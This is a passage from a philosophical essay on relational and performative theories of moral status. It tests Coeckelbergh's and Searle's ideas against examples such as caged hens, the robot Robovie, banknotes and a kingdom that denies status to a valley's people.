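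Coeckelbergh thinks people must judge in particular situations, and from various perspectives, which ways of seeing a thing are better, without a theory that settles it in advance. This seems sensible, and it is roughly what the girl did. But it only tells us how to look for a better way of seeing the rabbit and doesn't explain what makes one better. Closer acquaintance doesn't always make a person's view better, as the farmer with the caged hens shows. Benton answers that we should do our best to find out what counts as harm or comfort *for the animal*, by patient observation and sometimes by experiment. Coeckelbergh associates this with the detached attitude of a scientist, but the girl read about her rabbit without loving it any less, and Benton thinks people regularly and rightly do this within a shared form of life.

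Köhler suggests a version of the relational view that could explain what makes a response appropriate. He compares moral status to colour, as McDowell does with moral qualities. On this version, a thing has moral status if it produces moral concern in certain observers under certain conditions. To give the right result for Robovie, the conditions must exclude cases where people sense a mind that isn't there. The view can leave room for a different kind of concern, such as the respect someone might feel for a magnificent oak. But to apply it to robots and animals, we would need to know which of them have minds, one of the questions the relational approach was meant to avoid.

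Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could refuse to add this condition and say that Robovie did matter until the children found out how it worked. It would be harder for them to say the same of creatures whose suffering produces no response. They criticise industrial farms for treating animals as raw materials, and want people to examine the conditions that "deface" them. Most people never see the hens in such a farm, and to the company's accountants they may appear only as a cost per bird. The word "deface" suggests that the hens already had a face, but if what matters is how hens appear, and this is how they appear, it is unclear what the farm is hiding.

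Gunkel and Coeckelbergh might answer that people *would* respond to the hens if they met them. Many probably would, but many would also respond to Robovie. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need a reason to trust the first response over the second, and the obvious one is that the hens, unlike Robovie, can suffer from confinement.

The chapter also makes a more modest claim, that the relational approach works as "a mirror that reflects how we morally relate to other entities". This can be very useful for understanding the people who ascribe moral status, but not the things they ascribe it to. For instance, a farm manager may notice that he has always called the hens "units" and has never wondered why, but he will still have to look at the hens to find out whether they need more room.

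## Status conferred by speech and agreement

If everyone at a farming company calls its hens "units", treating a hen as a line in the accounts may come to seem normal. In 2023 Coeckelbergh extended his relational approach by arguing that people help to create a thing's moral status when they speak about it. If he is right, saying that hens matter does more to give them moral status than to report a status they already have. He borrows much of this idea from a theory about how people create money, marriages and governments.

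### What makes a banknote money

A stone functions as a hammer only because somebody uses it as one, but it can do the job because it is hard and heavy. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, says much the same of a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure. People can buy lunch with a twenty-dollar bill only because they collectively accept it as money, not because of its paper and ink. Searle calls this a status function, meaning one that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

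He illustrates the difference with a village wall. At first the wall keeps strangers out because they can't get over it. It slowly crumbles until only a line of stones remains. If people still accept that they may not cross the line, it keeps strangers out as the wall did, although anyone could step over it.

The rule has the general form "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States (C), for example, a slip of paper that the government's printers have produced in the right way (X) counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y). The status brings rights, duties and permissions, which Searle calls deontic powers. These give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. A driver with a parking ticket has a reason to pay the fine even if she doesn't want to.

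Facts about money are objective in one sense, since people can be wrong about what a bill is worth. But there would be no such facts if nobody had ever used money, so Searle calls them observer-relative. He contrasts them with facts about people's minds. A toothache exists only for the person who feels it, but it doesn't depend on what anybody else thinks of it.

Searle adds that the physical structure of money is only "more or less irrelevant", since money should be easy to recognise and carry, and hard to counterfeit. Snowballs, for example, would make a poor currency. In a passage that Barry Smith discusses in their exchange, *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle had once insisted that money needs some physical realisation, if only a blip on a computer disk. Smith doubted that this was true of the money in his bank account. Searle now agrees that a society could have money without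 any currency, as long as it recorded how much each person had. Similarly, a corporation has officers and a postal address but isn't a physical object. So people can create some statuses without any X to have them.

### Pigs and banknotes

Like money, moral status consists largely of reasons and duties, and nobody can find it by weighing or dissecting its bearer. Searle says that his dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but can't see him score a touchdown, because the physical facts alone don't make that a touchdown. In much the same way, a traveller who had never heard of rights might see a soldier drag a woman from her house but not see a violation of her rights.

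People have also created some statuses deliberately. They wrote declarations of human rights, which others could then appeal to. More recently, campaigners have created legal rights for rivers, an idea hardly anyone had thought of before.

But if everyone stops accepting a banknote, only a piece of paper is left. This may ruin the note's owner, but the wrong is to her, not to the paper. If everyone stops accepting that pigs matter, a burned pig will still be in pain. Feeling pain doesn't require knowing any rules, as seeing a touchdown does in Searle's example of the dog. The pig's pain doesn't prove that it still has moral status, but many people consider pain a reason to help, and the paper has nothing like it.

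### Declaring a moral status

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use words to do things rather than to describe them. By pronouncing a couple married, for example, a registrar creates the marriage. Searle calls utterances of this kind declarations. Judith Butler, who writes about gender, argues that people also create social realities through gestures and other acts, which they have to keep repeating.

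Coeckelbergh applies this to moral status, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call the result a performative way of expressing the relational approach. On this view, someone who says that refugees have human rights describes refugees, but also grants them those rights and presses other people to respect them. The rights then mean very little unless judges, border guards and neighbours keep acting as though refugees have them.

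Coeckelbergh thinks that people confer status through speech even when they believe they are only describing. Singer wrote *Animal Liberation* as an argument from facts about animals, but the book also changed how many readers thought about their food. Joanna Bryson, who had objected to Sophia's citizenship, criticised a paper that Coeckelbergh co-wrote for saying "citizenship" instead of "honorary citizenship". Coeckelbergh argues that if the two sides were only disagreeing about a fact, it would be hard to explain why the discussion became so heated. But people often get heated about facts, especially if a mistake could be dangerous. An engineer may shout at a colleague who calls a cracked bridge safe, even though whether the bridge is cracked doesn't depend on what either of them says.

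The performative view has a weak and a strong version. The weak version explains how moral status works in society, for example how refugees came to have a status that officials recognise. A moral realist can accept this version because it leaves open whether refugees would have been owed the same treatment if nobody had ever said so. On the strong version, moral status consists entirely of social facts that people create by speaking and acting. This is close to Rorty's claim that personhood is a matter of decision.

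Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can accept the weak version without ending up accepting the strong one. He argues that people know about moral status only through language, so it is unclear how they could separate a moral truth from their ways of talking. He adds that someone who insists that all humans *really* have rights, whatever anyone declares, is also trying to change how people behave.

Both points may be true, but they don't establish the strong version. A man who shouts "The ice is thin!" is using language and trying to make a skater turn back, but his shout doesn't change how thick the ice is. His warning can also be true, and a demand about refugees can presumably be true in the same way. Coeckelbergh considers a more cautious position, that there may be a moral truth nobody can reach directly. But doubt about what people can know doesn't imply that their declarations create whatever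 moral status there is.

### Who could make the declaration?

A wedding guest who pronounces the couple married does not marry them. A critic who replied to Coeckelbergh in 2024 asks what would make a declaration of moral status any more successful. The critic uses the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's distinction between declarations that rely on existing conventions and those that don't, and argues that neither kind explains how things get moral status.

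Where conventions exist, Searle gives four conditions for a successful declaration:

1. There is an institution that consists of more than language.
2. The speaker, and sometimes the hearer, has a special position in it.
3. By convention, saying certain words in this institution counts as making the declaration.
4. The speaker intends her words to create the fact they state.

Even if morality is an institution of some sort, no one in it has the authority to create moral status by declaring it. If a man tells his neighbour that toasters have moral status, she doesn't acquire a duty to her toaster. Giving everyone this authority wouldn't help, because people would declare opposite things. While Singer was arguing that animals have moral status, R. G. Frey was arguing that they don't. Singer had an effect because readers found his argument convincing, and a bare announcement would probably have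 had none. Bryson also doesn't meet the fourth condition. She believes that she is describing robots, so she doesn't intend to create a fact about their status, and by Searle's test she doesn't create one.

Some declarations don't need existing conventions. When children invent a game, one of them may say that the oak tree is "home", but this is only a proposal until the others play along. Similarly, anyone could propose that robots have moral status, and the proposal would succeed if the rest of society accepted it. The critic answers that acceptance is then what matters, and people can come to accept something that nobody has proposed. Blackburn argues along similar lines against Searle that conventions can grow slowly as people notice that everyone gains from them. It is hard to believe that families, for example, began with a declaration.

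Searle has replied that nobody needs to speak, as long as something happens that has the logical form of a declaration. It isn't clear what this could be. If he means only that people must think of robots as having moral status before they collectively accept that robots have it, hardly anyone would disagree.

Coeckelbergh might do better to rely on Butler than on Searle. A footpath can form across a field without anyone declaring it, because hundreds of people walk the same way, most of them without meaning to make a path. Dogs seem to have gained their place in many societies in much the same way. But just as the first person to cross the field doesn't make a path, the first person to say that robots have moral status doesn't give it to them. She may help to change what people accept, which is all the weak version needs.

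### Arguing about robots

The critic also thinks that if claims about moral status were declarations, people couldn't really disagree about them. Suppose Don comes from a community that treats robots kindly, and Susan from one that treats them as mere machines. Don can tell Susan that his community has declared that robots matter, and she can reply that hers hasn't. They would be like two parents who each announce a different name for their baby. But people from different cultures do argue about moral status and give reasons. Don might say that robots can be lonely. Susan might agree that loneliness would matter and ask why he thinks a robot feels it.

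The critic therefore proposes that claims about moral status are assertions. People can use the same words for different purposes. For example, "I'll be there" can be a promise from a friend or a warning from an enemy. Similarly, "robots have moral status" can be an assertion rather than a declaration. Asserting something means presenting it as true and, usually, trying to convince somebody of it. Nobody needs a special office to do this, and the listener can ask for reasons.

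This is a much better account of what Don and Susan are doing. It doesn't refute the strong version, though, because people also make assertions about things that exist by agreement, such as banknotes and the rules of chess. Moral status could also exist by agreement, even if nobody ever conferred it just by speaking.

However, this would bring back the problem about disagreement. A Frenchwoman who says that people drive on the right isn't contradicting an Englishman who says that they drive on the left, once each adds "in my country". If moral status were a fact about what each community accepts, Don and Susan wouldn't be contradicting each other either. A defender of the strong version could say that they are really discussing which status to confer, as members of parliament debate a bill before it becomes law. This is a good answer, since members of parliament do disagree. But a member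 who wants to change the law can't defend the change by saying that it is already the law. So Don will have to say something about robots, such as that they can be lonely, or about what would happen if people treated them badly.

### Does anything go?

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that relational accounts of moral status are relativist. If a thing's status depends on how people feel about it or decide to respond to it, then it seems that no judgment about its status could be wrong. The objection is most serious for humans. *Dangerous liaisons* describes philosophers who think that human moral status also derives from practices through which people come to respect and value each other. If so, it is unclear whether people whom nobody respects have moral status.

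Coeckelbergh answers that social facts constrain individuals. A shopper can't decide that her ten-dollar bill is worth fifty, and once a society has established human rights, an official who dislikes foreigners can't decide that they have none. There are also limits on what people can sensibly say. Coeckelbergh thinks that if he announced today that some humans have no moral status, most people would ignore him. He accepts that moral status is relative to a society, but not that it depends on what each person thinks.

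Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that relativism need not mean having no standards. They quote Robert Scott, who holds that people must establish standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. They also cite Charles Ess, whose "ethical pluralism" is meant to lie between relativism and absolutism. On his view, different cultures can share a norm and apply it differently. For example, two societies might both require respect for the dead, though one buries them and the other cremates them.

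These answers show that a relational view needn't let each individual do as he likes. But suppose a kingdom has declared that people from a certain valley have no moral status. Judges, priests and schoolteachers repeat this every day, and anyone may take a child from the valley to work in the mines. A miller hides one of these children in her barn.

In this kingdom, the social facts constrain the miller. She can no more decide that the child has moral status than the shopper can decide what her bill is worth. The limits on what people can sensibly say also constrain her, because her neighbours will find her claim that the child matters absurd. Coeckelbergh admits that the majority isn't necessarily right, but on the strong version he has trouble saying what it could be wrong about, as Rorty did over slavery. He also mentions the option of being a relativist only about what societies *do*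 accept and not about what they *should* accept. That would let him condemn the kingdom, but he would have to give up the strong version.

Pluralism gives the miller more grounds to object. If people have to set standards together, she can object that nobody consulted the valley, and if the kingdom has a norm against harming the innocent, she can say that it is misapplying its own norm. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also mention Rosi Braidotti, who wants to respect the viewpoints of people with different degrees of power, which would include the valley people's view of the mines.

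But a judge could reply that the kingdom's standards are for those who have moral status, and that the kingdom understands the norm against harming the innocent in the same way. The miller would then have to explain why the valley should have a say. She can't answer that the kingdom has agreed to give it one, but she could answer that its people have lives that can go well or badly, and that they can speak for themselves. She would then be offering facts about the valley's people as a reason for including the valley in any agreement.

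### Rights that nobody recognises

Searle ran into a similar difficulty when he applied his theory to human rights. Burman explains in *The ontology of human rights and obligations* that Searle treats being human as a status, like being married, that carries certain rights. But a status function exists only if people accept it, and Frank Hindriks objects that people have human rights even where nobody recognises them.

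Searle answers by comparing human rights with citizenship. American officials have sometimes denied the rights of citizens to people born in the United States. We can say either that these people lost their rights or that they kept them and the officials failed to recognise those rights. Searle thinks we can say the same about human rights.

Burman replies that this works only for particular cases of a rule that people already accept. An official can wrongly deny a man citizenship only if people accept a rule about who is a citizen. Similarly, if the kingdom had a law that gave rights to all humans, and its judges ignored it in the valley, Searle could say that the people there had rights all along. But the kingdom has no such law. Burman also asks about societies in which nobody has thought of human rights. People who believe that rights are natural will say that humans have them there too,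 and a status function can't explain how.

Susan James, whom Burman discusses, accepts that rights depend on institutions. She thinks a person has a right only if it is effectively enforceable, which requires, among other things, somebody who can and will carry out the corresponding duty. Saladin Meckled-Garcia objects that there would then be no rights violations where people are worst protected, because they would have no rights to violate. James agrees, but adds that it can still be wrong or unjust to treat people in these ways, and that one can argue that the rights ought to exist. So she could say that the mine-owner wrongs the child without violating her rights. A defender of the strong version can't say this so easily, because on that version right and wrong are also only what a society has established.

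Searle tries to justify at least one human right, the right to free speech. He argues that humans are animals that perform speech acts, and that this is a valuable part of their lives. Burman suggests that this justification could explain why the right exists, while the status function explains only how a society recognises it. The people of the valley would then have had a right to speak before anyone accepted that they did. But Burman points out that this is no longer an institutional account of human rights. It also makes the right fit something about the people who have it, namely that they speak.

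### Choosing what to confer it on

Someone might still say that people create moral status by agreement and that some agreements are better than others. She would then need to explain why it is better to confer the status on one thing than on another.

Searle distinguishes statuses that give their bearer a new power from those that permit the bearer to use an ability it already has. A banknote cannot buy anything until people give it that power, whereas a licensed driver could drive before she had a licence. The examiner therefore has to find out whether she can drive before he passes her. Searle compares this with a court, which finds that the defendant did what he is accused of before pronouncing him guilty. He calls this an "assertive declaration" because the new status follows a finding of fact.

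The examiner gives the driver a new status rather than recording one the driver already had, but licensing someone who can't steer is still a mistake. Like Sophia's citizenship, the license can be legally valid and not suit its holder. Moral status could also be something people confer, and there could still be good reasons to confer it on pigs and not on parking meters.

People choose one material over another for money because it is more convenient for those who use it. A country that replaces silver coins with paper notes does not wrong the silver. By contrast, the natural reason for a parliament to extend its animal welfare laws to crabs is that crabs can probably suffer. If scientists later discovered that they can't, the parliament would have lost its main reason for the change.

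Agreement has a further limit, because to have moral status is to matter for one's own sake. A town could pass a law to protect a particular pebble and fine anyone who moved it. The townspeople could obey this law perfectly, but they couldn't make anything good or bad for the pebble by voting. If they had a reason for the law, it would probably concern someone else, such as the widow of the man who found it. Corporations are similar. The law lets a corporation own property and make contracts, mainly for the benefit of the people who invest in it or deal with it. (The campaigners for rivers may believe that pollution is bad for the river itself. If so, they are giving a reason about the river, and others can ask whether it is true.)

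If people confer moral status, they still need reasons for conferring it on one thing and not another. If the status is to be for the sake of its bearer, at least some of these reasons must be about the bearer. This is enough for the dependence reading of fit, but it doesn't show that there was already a moral fact for people to copy. Similarly, passing a driving test is a reason to grant someone a licence, but the person doesn't have a licence until it is granted.

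But a test can be applied consistently and still use the wrong standard. The kingdom could make birth outside the valley its standard for moral status, and its clerks could apply it as consistently as any racist applies his. The miller would say that birthplace is the wrong thing to check. She couldn't support this by citing another declaration, because the kingdom has made none in her favour. She might make a better case by taking a clerk down the mine to hear the child cough.
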